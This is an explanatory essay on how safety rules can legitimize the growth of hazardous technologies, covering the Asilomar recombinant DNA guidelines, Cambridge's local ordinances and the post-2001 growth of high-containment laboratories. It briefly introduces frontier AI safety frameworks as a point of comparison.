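# Historical safety regimes that legitimized the expansion of hazardous technologies, and how frontier AI safety frameworks compare

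## What does it mean for safety rules to legitimize a dangerous activity?

Most hazardous technologies come with safety rules, such as exposure limits for chemicals, licences for reactors, and barriers and procedures for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Legislators, regulators, professional bodies and companies write these rules to reduce harm, and they often succeed. But historians and sociologists of technology have pointed out that rules which make a dangerous activity look manageable can also make it acceptable, so that people who might have stopped it let it continue. The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz makes a very broad version of this claim in *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, an essay drawn from his book *Happy Apocalypse*. He writes that safety standards, authorisation procedures and health surveys "generally had the effect of legitimising technological faits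 accomplis", meaning technologies already in place. Others have made narrower versions about recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), high-containment laboratories, nuclear power, nuclear weapons testing and low-tar cigarettes.

A safety rule can make every reactor, laboratory or cigarette safer and still increase the total harm to society if the rule causes the activity to grow enough.

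### The basic terms

A *safety regime* is the set of standards, institutions and practices used to control an activity's hazards, whether voluntary or legally binding. At a popular but dangerous beach, it consists of the lifeguards, the coloured flags and the by-law on where people may swim. To *legitimize* an activity is to make it acceptable to the public, regulators or funders, so that it continues or grows. The lifeguards legitimize swimming when parents who used to keep their children away begin to bring them. *Risk per unit* is the expected harm from one swim (or one reactor, or one cigarette), and *total harm* is that harm added up over all the swims in a summer.

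An *enabling regime* is a safety regime that helped an activity continue or grow, such as a lifeguard service that brings more swimmers to a beach. A *constraining regime* is one that ended the activity or kept it below the level it would otherwise have reached, such as a by-law that admits two hundred swimmers a day and turns the rest away. Both kinds may make each swim safer, but the labels describe their effect on how much people swim.

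*Containment* means physical or biological barriers that keep a hazardous agent from escaping, like the lined tank that keeps the town's sewage out of the bathing water. A *proxy measure* is a quantity that a standard uses in place of the harm itself, such as the bacteria count the council relies on because it cannot count how many swimmers fall ill. A *stop rule* is a condition, set in advance, under which the activity must halt, such as waves above two metres, when a red flag goes up. A *moratorium* is a temporary halt, by agreement or by order, as when the council closes the beach for a month while engineers look for a leak.

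*Acceptable risk* is a level of risk that a regulator or society decides to tolerate in return for a benefit. A town accepts some risk if it keeps its beach open knowing that a swimmer drowns there about every ten years. The term was questioned even within industry. Duncan (1975), the head of health and safety at British Steel, wrote in *Industrial problems posed by carcinogens* that the phrase "acceptable degree of risk" raises, or in his words "begs", "many questions", some scientific, some economic or political, and some personal.

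A *frontier AI safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. Some developers call theirs a responsible scaling policy or a preparedness framework. A boat-hire firm on the beach would have something similar if it published a rule that its faster boats go out only with a trained driver. A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous AI ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In the boat firm's rule, it is the engine size at which a trained driver becomes compulsory.

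### How rules can help an activity grow

Safety rules can legitimize a dangerous activity in at least five ways. One is by ending a moratorium. People usually call a halt because nobody knows which precautions would be enough, so once experts or officials specify them, the reason for the halt is gone. Recombinant DNA research followed this course. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, scientists appealed for a voluntary moratorium until an international conference could assess the risks. The conference, held at Asilomar in California in 1975, adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk.

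Rules also reassure the people who use a product or live beside a plant. Fairchild and Colgrove (2004), in *Out of the Ashes*, describe how American federal and voluntary health agencies endorsed the idea of "safer" cigarettes from 1964 to the early 1980s. Investors want reassurance too. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that biotechnology firms around Boston came to welcome local rules because settled rules made a town a more predictable place to build. This reassurance may or may not be justified. The sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992), in *Risk Society*, thought that permitted levels of toxins worked as a "symbolic tranquilizer pill", a sign that somebody was making an effort.

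An industry or profession can adopt modest rules of its own to ward off harsher ones from outside. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes by firms dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter environmental law. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments measured demand for law, not what legislatures then do, so they support only part of the mechanism. People do sometimes act on this motive. *Trust in Science* quotes Paul Berg, a leader of the call for the recombinant DNA pause, who wrote that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Forestalling a law is not necessarily a loss, since the law might have been a bad one or a costlier way to achieve the same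 end.

Safety rules can also shape liability, meaning what an operator owes when harm occurs. If the law sets a permitted level, a firm that stayed under it has a ready defence. Beck made this point with a joke about a gang of poisoners who stand before their victim and assure the judge that each of them kept well below the acceptable level. A fixed compensation scheme turns an unpredictable threat into a cost that the firm can budget for. The bookseller Akademika summarizes Fressoz's book as arguing that the polluter-pays principle emerged in the nineteenth century to legitimize the chemical industry. But liability can also discourage safer products. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) reports that tobacco companies' efforts to develop a "safe" cigarette waned in the 1980s, partly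 because lawyers feared that success would create liabilities for the companies' other brands.

### From "whether" to "how"

Finally, safety rules legitimize a dangerous activity by shifting the dispute from whether to do it at all to the conditions for doing it.

In *The Whale and the Reactor*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner traced part of this change to the word "risk". During the 1970s, he observed, people began to discuss as risks what they had previously discussed as dangers or health hazards. In ordinary speech, a hazard is something to avoid or eliminate. If there is a deep open pit beside the path that children take to school, somebody must fill it or fence it off, and nobody needs a study first. A risk is something that one may decide to take in the hope of gain, as an investor or a gambler does. Anyone who calls a practice a risk therefore grants that it brings some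 good and, Winner added, tacitly grants that the people worried about it receive a share of that good.

People who agree to weigh a danger need measurements, and the measurements are uncertain. Winner's example is a study for the Environmental Protection Agency at Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. The geneticist who wrote it found that the chemicals might be responsible for much of the apparent increase in residents' chromosome damage, but he advised caution in interpreting the results because he had no contemporary control group. Cost-benefit calculations give people more reasons to hesitate before acting, and comparisons with driving or skiing make the worried look foolish. Meanwhile the practice continues, because the burden of proof rests on whoever wants to change it. Winner compared environmentalists who enter a debate about risk to a newcomer to Las Vegas joining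 a poker game with the cards stacked against him.

This argument is more about risk assessment than safety rules, and applying it to them raises problems. Winner complained that talk of risk delays limits, but in some of his own examples of hazards that were dealt with plainly, the activity survived. State legislatures in New England passed regulations after head-on train collisions, and the maker of the Comet, an early British jet airliner, redesigned it after several had crashed. Railways and jet travel kept growing. By contrast, Winner named thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as an obvious case of a technology that people came to judge a menace. Calling something a hazard means insisting that the danger be removed, which may or may not require ending the activity. Winner also accepted "risk" as the right word for early recombinant DNA research, where the uncertainty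 was real. He feared that the habit of talking about risk would persist, so that regulators would approve any genetic alteration that had no quantifiable risk and nobody would ask whether humans should direct their own evolution.

Beck argued that setting a permitted level for a pollutant legitimizes the pollution below it. "Whoever limits pollution has also concurred in it," he wrote, and he called such levels "blank checks" to poison nature and mankind a bit. In his account, a decree on pesticide residues in food settles how much poisoning is permissible without asking whether any is. Producers who stay below the limit have by definition poisoned nobody, and substances missing from the list circulate freely, as if their absence proved them harmless. Each limit also covers a single substance, while people take in all of them together, so total exposure can rise even if every producer complies.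 This is the same gap between risk per unit and total harm. Beck cited West German limits on sulphur dioxide that allowed twice the concentration at which investigators had found children suffering surprisingly often from pseudo-croup, a choking cough.

Duncan, however, thought "zero exposure" an unreal idea unless the agent was to be banned. He spoke for a steelmaker, but the logic is sound. Every limit short of a ban accepts some pollution, so Beck's sentence is true of both the strictest and the laxest limits and can't distinguish a limit that licensed pollution from one that reduced it. Beck himself acknowledged that permitted levels may prevent the very worst. The effect of a decree depends on what would have happened without it. It enabled a substance's use if parliament would otherwise have banned the substance, and constrained factories if they would otherwise have released as much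 as they liked.

### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose that an activity takes place at 100 sites, each with a 1% chance of an accident in any year. That is an average of 1 accident a year (100 × 0.01). A safety standard then cuts the yearly chance at each site to 0.25%, and the activity grows to 600 sites. Although each site is now four times safer, the average rises by half, to 1.5 accidents a year (600 × 0.0025).

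Whether the standard is to blame depends on how many sites there would have been without it.

| Sites without the standard | Accidents a year without it | Accidents a year with it | Effect of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.5 | adds 0.5 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |
| 300 | 3 | 1.5 | prevents 1.5 |
| 600 | 6 | 1.5 | prevents 4.5 |

If the activity would have grown to 600 sites without the standard, the standard prevented 4.5 accidents a year. If it would have stayed at 100, the standard added 0.5. The break-even point is 150 sites, so the standard increased harm only if it caused more than 450 of the 500 new sites. Showing that the rules legitimized expansion therefore doesn't show that they increased harm. In the row with 300 sites, the standard caused the activity to double and still prevented 1.5 accidents a year.

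Two considerations weaken the case for the standard. First, operators might have become more careful without it. If they would have halved the chance of an accident to 0.5% on their own, the break-even point moves up to 300 sites. Second, harm does not always grow in proportion to scale. Stilgoe, in *Figuring on Biggering*, compares a single car, which endangers the people near it, with thousands of cars, which clog and pollute a city and eventually force its redesign. Multiplying the first car's risk by a thousand would miss most of those effects.

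The claim that a regime legitimized expansion is therefore a claim about what would have happened without the rules. Growth after the rules took effect is weak evidence by itself, since the activity reaches 600 sites in every row of the table. Better evidence would be that funders or neighbours had held back and gave the rules as their reason for relenting, that a ban was a real possibility when the rules arrived, or that the activity grew more slowly in places without them. If the technology was already in place, as Fressoz's phrase about faits accomplis suggests, the rules cannot explain why it began, and the question is whether its opponents could still have reversed it. Fressoz thinks that opposition was often serious. He rejects Beck's view that society has only recently begun to question its own progress, and argues that earlier societies knew the dangers and found ways to proceed anyway,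 which he calls "disinhibition".

### Intention and value

Safety rules can help a dangerous activity expand whether or not anyone intended them to. In *Book Review*, a review of *Happy Apocalypse*, Gralla reads Fressoz as arguing that the industrial regulations of the early nineteenth century were never designed to rein in environmental destruction. Winner explicitly declined to claim that most talk of risk had a deliberate purpose, and thought its bias arose by chance. The advice to smoke low-tar cigarettes, for example, could be given in good faith. In *Tobacco Harm Reduction and the Evolution of Nicotine Dependence*, Parascandola (2011) recalls that medical experts in the 1960s and 1970s advised smokers who could not quit to switch to brands with less tar and nicotine, at a time when survey data suggested that switchers did not compensate by taking in more. Conversely, a company may find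 itself bound by rules it wrote to avoid a law.

Growth legitimized by safety rules is not always bad. Akademika's summary of Fressoz's book includes vaccination, which clinical experts around 1800 presented as completely benign. Few people today would wish that fewer of their ancestors had accepted it. In the worked example, 500 additional sites might well be worth an extra half an accident a year, depending on what the sites produce and whether the people who benefit also live next door. *Safe‐by‐Design*, a study of Dutch views on biotechnology, says that what one person considers an unacceptable risk "another can find perfectly acceptable".

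People now disagree about whether AI safety frameworks restrain the technology or make its expansion acceptable. The debate is current because developers of the most capable systems publish frameworks that set conditions for building stronger ones, while governments decide how far to regulate AI. Writing in 2023 about the British government's proposal for "responsible capability scaling", Stilgoe argued that governments cannot trust companies to scale responsibly by themselves.

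## Did the Asilomar guidelines let genetic engineering go ahead?

Some research on recombinant DNA stopped in the summer of 1974 and resumed after February 1975, under rules the researchers had drafted themselves. When researchers put this DNA into a living cell, usually a bacterium, the DNA multiplies as the cell divides, and the cell may also make the protein the foreign gene encodes.

### The pause of 1974

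The worry began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course on Long Island, and her instructor telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) says that Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral source, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the chief American funder of biomedical research, when it put its rules for this research into force and revised them.

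Nobody knew how dangerous such experiments were. At a smaller conference in January 1973, virologists reviewed the evidence that known viruses caused cancer in humans and found no convincing case. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available records showed no change in their cancer rates. But *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025, *Journal of the History of Biology*) reports that when Berg tested the blood of his own staff, every one of them had antibodies to SV40. The virus had already passed from the dishes into the people working with it, though none of them reported an illness.

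By 1973 the technique had also become easy. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA it has cut. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used it to splice together DNA carrying antibiotic resistance and grow the result in *E. coli*. Biologists who heard about the work at a conference in June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

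Berg's committee published its answer as a letter in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses to other viral DNA or to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The committee asked researchers who wanted to insert other animal DNA only to weigh their plans carefully. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

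The moratorium was voluntary and covered only part of the field. It would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The second condition was quicker to meet, because a committee could specify precautions in a few days, while evaluating the hazards required experiments, including some that were on hold.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

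The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 molecular biologists came, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg decided the final list himself, and no organization sent delegates. A few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

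The organizers restricted the agenda as well as the guest list. Yi, drawing on the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky's history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), reports that David Baltimore, one of the organizers, set aside human genetic engineering and military uses in his opening remarks. The organizers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but they did not invite him. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had a part in the decision. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

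Even on laboratory safety, the experts had limited experience. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause one, and they sheepishly admitted to too little experience. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Others thought the danger came from viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wrote a one-person minority report arguing that work with animal-virus DNA should wait until researchers had safer carriers for it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the plasmid panel's restrictions.

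Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on what participants called biological containment, which meant designing plasmids, viruses and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. If escaped microbes died anyway, a leak would matter less, and researchers could do more work without elaborate physical containment.

On the Wednesday evening, Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to unite and produce their own agreement. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, worried instead that a detailed agreement would itself be turned into legislation.

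The organizers spent that night drafting a statement. In the morning Brenner proposed a show of hands on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority supported it. Shortly after noon Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording. The next day a new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

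The rules ended the moratorium, and the participants said so as they voted. But this doesn't show that research would have stayed halted without them. Nobody could enforce the 1974 letter, and three of the known votes against the proposals came from people who found them too restrictive or objected to how they were being passed. If Asilomar had ended in deadlock, some laboratories would probably have resumed work with fewer precautions.

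### Matching hazard to containment

The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They replaced the question of whether an experiment should happen with a procedure for deciding where and in what organism it could happen. A researcher looked up the experiment's estimated hazard and matched it to a combination of physical and biological containment.

Physical containment had four levels, similar to today's laboratory biosafety levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory whose staff followed good microbiological practice. P2 added limits on who could enter and safety cabinets for work that produced airborne droplets. P3 required controlled entry and inward airflow. P4 required a sealed unit with airlocks, where workers changed their clothes, showered on the way out and sterilized all waste.

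Biological containment had three levels, named for *E. coli* K-12. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain with plasmids that do not readily move to other bacteria. EK2 required a strain or plasmid weakened so that no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals or people. Biological and physical containment could substitute for each other, so researchers using a weaker microbe could work in a laboratory with less physical containment.

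The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment altogether. Researchers were not to clone genes for potent toxins or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, release recombinant organisms into the environment, or transfer resistance to a drug doctors relied on into microbes that did not acquire it naturally. They were also not to grow cultures larger than ten litres if the DNA was known to make a harmful product.

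The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how the procedure worked. Diabetics then depended on insulin from slaughtered animals. The obvious approach was to take DNA from human cells and grow it in *E. coli*. But scientists suspected that the DNA of higher organisms might contain dormant tumour viruses, and that those in human or monkey DNA would be the most likely to infect people. The guidelines therefore required either P3 with an EK3 strain or P4 with an EK2 strain. No certified EK3 strain existed, so work on human insulin required a P4 laboratory, and there were very few of those. Work on rat insulin required only P3 with an EK2 strain.

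Three groups dealt with the restrictions differently. At UCSF, a young researcher working on the rat gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory learned of the breach on 4 February 1977, kept working with the bacteria for some weeks and then destroyed them. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his experiments to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British biological warfare research centre, where, Yi says, his team managed to clone only rat genes. Boyer, who had founded Genentech in 1976, did not want to work in a P4 laboratory, so he hired chemists to build the insulin gene from scratch. A synthetic gene could not carry an unknown virus, so the restrictions on natural human DNA did not apply to it. Genentech made insulin this way in September 1978 and signed a contract with the drug company Eli Lilly. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later recalled that the recombinant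 DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

In this case, the guidelines restricted one method and so encouraged another, which turned out to be better commercially. Nobody had measured the danger of any of these experiments, so the guidelines used how closely an organism was related to humans as a proxy. That was a reasonable guide to the risk from tumour viruses, but a poor one to whether the product of a particular gene would hurt anyone.

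### Cambridge votes, and Congress does not

The NIH guidelines left decisions with researchers, their institutions and their funder. The guidelines included no role for local residents, who became involved anyway in 1976. Scheffler traces the episode to Harvard, which had announced a public meeting about "renovating" its Biological Laboratories in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, although the plan was for a P3 laboratory. Several Harvard biologists objected, a Boston weekly ran a cover story, and a secretary put it on the desk of Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had spent years picking fights with the university.

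Vellucci held hearings and asked whether such work belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities. When a biochemist offered assurances, he recalled waking one morning to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. The city council used its public health powers to impose a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in Cambridge. It also appointed a review board of clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor, along with Krimsky. In January 1977 the board endorsed the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health monitoring, and the council banned P4 experiments.

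The ordinance constrained researchers. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it forbade NIH-permitted research he wanted to do, and Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. Still, the city had already stopped the work once, and the board could have said no, but it chose to license most of it. The board, made up largely of lay people, also declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge" and confined itself to safety, much as the scientists at Asilomar had.

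Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, including one sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy in 1977 that would have created a national commission for the purpose. Biologists, prominently Cohen, lobbied hard against legislation, and none of the bills became law. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), called the result a "non-decision". Without legislation, the NIH could enforce its guidelines only by threatening to withhold grants, so they bound universities but not private companies, just as companies were becoming interested in the research.

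The failure of the bills shows at most that the guidelines headed off stricter regulation, because the bills would have regulated the work rather than prohibited it. The guidelines may have helped defeat them, as the experiments on voluntary programmes and the demand for law might suggest. They gave opponents an existing system to point to, and legislators debated whether the NIH's committee provided enough oversight.

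### What companies wanted from rules

Some firms followed the guidelines voluntarily. Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted their plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee, which by 1980 was reviewing such proposals and writing safety standards for them. In the foreword to Fredrickson's 2001 memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, notes that Fredrickson took satisfaction in having helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the manufacturing plant. This suggests that the regime Fredrickson ran served, at least in part, to enable the technology.

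Local rules offer a better test, because some towns had them and others did not. In California, the early firms settled where they met little interference. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco, and Cetus, which was based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's rapid early growth in California partly to the state's looser regulation.

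The pattern was different around Boston. In late 1980 the Genetics Institute, a firm founded by a Harvard biochemist, chose a building in Somerville, which had no ordinance on genetic engineering because it had no academic research in the field. Two hundred residents came to a meeting about it, the aldermen refused to issue a permit, and the city seemed ready to consider a complete ban. The firm moved to Boston, again met organized opposition from neighbours, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Biogen had already decided that Cambridge was preferable because the dispute there was over. Biogen's enquiry about the city's rules revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed them in 1978, and the company helped write the replacement. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a yearly review of its permit, which might put a plant costing millions at risk.

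Scheffler thinks these regulations enabled the industry, and the Somerville episode supports him. But the comparison is flawed, because both firms also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Cambridge would have attracted them under almost any rules short of a ban. The Californian firms also did well without such ordinances. Comparing the two regions suggests that rules help an industry grow when it would otherwise face open-ended opposition, but do little for it when people would otherwise be indifferent. The Cambridge ordinance helped Biogen more by ending the argument than by making its work safer. By 2024, long after most biologists had stopped worrying, some ninety communities in Greater Boston had regulations, and a biotechnology trade group ranked towns from bronze to platinum by how ready they were for laboratories.

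By 1982 the city needed the taxes, and Vellucci had changed his mind too. Scheffler recounts that before a vote that year, Vellucci privately warned the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing, but told him not to worry because he wanted the firm in the city.

### Loosening the rules

The Asilomar restrictions held, in substance, until the end of 1978. Two findings weakened the case for them. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn *E. coli* K-12 into a dangerous gut pathogen by accident. The plasmid panel's report at Asilomar had included similar calculations, but Fredrickson thinks the debate there moved too fast for anyone to reflect on them. Biologists also discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove, so a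 stretch of natural animal DNA would rarely yield a working protein in *E. coli*.

Both findings were good reasons to relax the rules on university experiments with K-12. They were less relevant to other host organisms or to the commercial method. Genentech's synthetic genes had no introns, and the company had designed them so that bacteria would turn them into protein. The case for letting bacteria make insulin in bulk had to rest on a separate, sound argument that insulin would be harmless if it leaked.

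The guidelines loosened slowly at first. Walters blames the 1976 text, which set out no clear process for its own revision, so proposals to change it could look like attempts to break it. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973, thought the committee was moving too slowly. The guidelines then loosened quickly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 local institutions had taken over what oversight remained. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's own organizers supported proposals to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson resisted because he wanted to keep an expert body that would "simultaneously reassure the public and policymakers", as Walters puts it.

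### Self-government or a narrowed question?

The organizers and their defenders say that scientists governed themselves. In their account, researchers spotted a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, stopped, set cautious rules and loosened them as evidence came in. Much of the record supports this account. No epidemic or cancer from recombinant DNA appeared, and Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. The NIH committee met in public and published its papers, and the agency could punish researchers who broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorization, and Fredrickson imposed penalties that cost him grants.

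Critics see the same events as experts keeping control. They argue that Asilomar turned a broad question, what people should do with the power to alter living things, into a technical one about leaks, which only molecular biologists could answer. Krimsky's evidence about the agenda is strong, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, on the European side of the story, shows that leaving out the broader question was a choice. In 1971 Berg had debated the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering with about eighty colleagues in Sicily, in a session on its political and social implications. The public also connected the technical and social questions. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that linked the research to altering human beings and creating "armies of obedient slaves".

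The critics also make a strong point about commercial interests. Cohen filed an invention disclosure on gene cloning with Stanford in June 1974, weeks before the publication of the letter he and Boyer signed, and the university applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium. Two weeks before Asilomar, a Stanford licensing manager recorded discussions about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg knew of the application, and Yi reports the historian Matthew Cobb's view that Berg feared publicity about it would derail the safety talks. Few of those who voted at Asilomar knew that some of their colleagues could have a commercial interest in the outcome, through their universities if not personally.

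Self-government also depended on researchers taking the rules seriously, and some did not. An observer in Boyer's laboratory during the insulin race wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Neither side can claim the absence of accidents as proof. Fredrickson himself argues that any verdict on Asilomar should leave out the later safety record, since nobody had it in 1975. The hazards stayed hypothetical because of how *E. coli* and animal genes work, and would have stayed so under laxer or stricter rules. The growth of recombinant DNA research seems to have done very little harm, but this vindicates the technology more than the procedure for approving it.

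Critics need to show that a more public process would have decided differently. The closest test is Cambridge, where the public did get control and, after several months, allowed nearly everything the scientists had wanted. This suggests that Berg and his colleagues, who had feared crippling restrictions from an open debate, had less to fear than they thought. But the question had already been narrowed by the time it reached the Cambridge board, which had the NIH guidelines in front of it. Nobody at the time asked an American public body to decide whether genetic engineering should go ahead at all, or who should own it.

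For the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, twice as many as Berg had invited, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (*Science*, 2025) argued that Asilomar's legacy lies less in any rule it made than in its model of scientific self-regulation, which people now celebrate as a precedent for other technologies. Walters had already recommended the NIH committee's early years as a model "eminently applicable to other emerging fields", but with a condition that the celebrations tend to omit. He said there were good theoretical reasons to separate the body that oversees research from the body that pays for it, whereas the NIH did both in the 1970s.

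## Did high-containment laboratories limit dangerous pathogen research or help it grow?

The NIH's rules for recombinant DNA specified the kind of laboratory a risky experiment needed. Microbiologists take the same approach to natural pathogens already known to be dangerous, such as anthrax and Ebola. Since 2001, governments and universities have built many more laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. Money and fear drove most of that growth, and safety standards contributed little. The standards mattered more for a small class of experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists and officials repeatedly paused these experiments, then allowed them again under stricter conditions.

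### Four levels

The NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have published a laboratory safety manual since 1984. It divides work with microbes into four biosafety levels (BSL), which closely match the P1 to P4 levels for recombinant DNA. The table draws on the summary in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

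| Level | Kind of agent | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill consistently | Ordinary good practice, a bench and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Causes of human disease that enter through cuts, the mouth or the eyes | Limited access, warning signs, care with needles, ventilated safety cabinets for work that splashes, a steam sterilizer |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can spread through the air, such as those that cause tularaemia and Q fever | Cabinets for all open work, self-closing double doors, air that flows inward and does not recirculate, decontamination of all waste |
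| BSL-4 | Exotic agents with a high risk of fatal disease, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses | A separate building or sealed zone with its own air supply, a shower on the way out, and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with piped air |

"High containment" usually means BSL-3 and BSL-4. Others outside biology have imitated the biosafety scale, including the AI company Anthropic, which modelled its AI safety levels on it.

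To choose the right level, a biosafety officer first considers how easily the agent infects people, how it spreads, how ill it makes them, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The officer then considers what the researcher wants to do with it. A hospital technician can test a patient's sample for anthrax at BSL-2, but a scientist who exposes animals to airborne anthrax spores should work at BSL-3. Because the level is assigned to the work rather than the building, the same room may need different precautions on different days. The experiment can go ahead if the institution has a suitable room; otherwise the researcher must find or build one, or abandon the experiment.

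Requiring high containment limits research, because many institutions don't have the necessary laboratories. CDC officials told the GAO that a BSL-4 laboratory costs so much that nobody would build one without intending to work on the agents that require it. But no biosafety level prohibits research. Every pathogen has a matching level, and choosing it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the experiment is worth doing.

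The manual is also only advice. No American law covered all high-containment laboratories when the GAO reported in 2009, but the law did regulate anyone holding "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins the government lists as potentially serious threats to the public, crops or livestock. Holders must register, pass background checks and admit inspectors, who treat parts of the manual as requirements. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 institutions or individuals for possible violations, and 13 had paid fines totalling about $2 million.

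### Who paid for the laboratories

For most of the half-century before 2009, the only American institutions with BSL-4 laboratories were the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the CDC in Atlanta. Three more opened between 1990 and 2000. By June 2009 the country had seven in operation and expected to have thirteen.

The number of BSL-3 laboratories grew faster. The GAO counted 415 on the CDC's select-agent register in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008, and its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported 1,495 in 2010. These counts are rough because they leave out laboratories that hold no select agents, and because owners could count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. Full registration was also new in 2004, so some of the early rise may be existing laboratories joining the register. Nobody has a complete count of BSL-3 laboratories, and CSET's *Mapping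 Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* had to estimate their locations from the scientific papers they produce.

A survey of state public health laboratories includes data from before the boom. States had 69 BSL-3 laboratories in 2001, 71 in 2002 and 139 in 2003.

That jump was almost certainly a response to the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, when someone mailed letters containing spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress responded with about $1 billion a year for new biodefence research. States spent public health preparedness funds on BSL-3 rooms, and the NIH's infectious disease institute paid for thirteen regional BSL-3 laboratories at universities. In 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick had carried out the attacks alone. If the FBI was right, the government built hundreds more high-containment laboratories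 in response to an attack that came from inside one.

The timing separates the effect of the money from the effect of the standards. In the seventeen years between the safety manual's publication and the letters, the number of BSL-4 laboratories rose by three. Laboratories working on select agents that threaten animals and plants register with the Department of Agriculture. They follow rules largely identical to the CDC's but received less biodefence money, and their number barely grew. The register listed 290 BSL-3 laboratories in 2004 and 303 in 2007, and the count then fell to 281 after eight institutions moved to the CDC's list.

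Still, because the standards defined a BSL-3 laboratory, an agency that wanted "capacity" against bioterrorism could order one, and a university could advertise one. CDC officials said that many owners built to BSL-3 in anticipation of future work but planned to operate at BSL-2 for some time. The high cost of containment had been the main limit on the number of laboratories, and government funding removed that limit.

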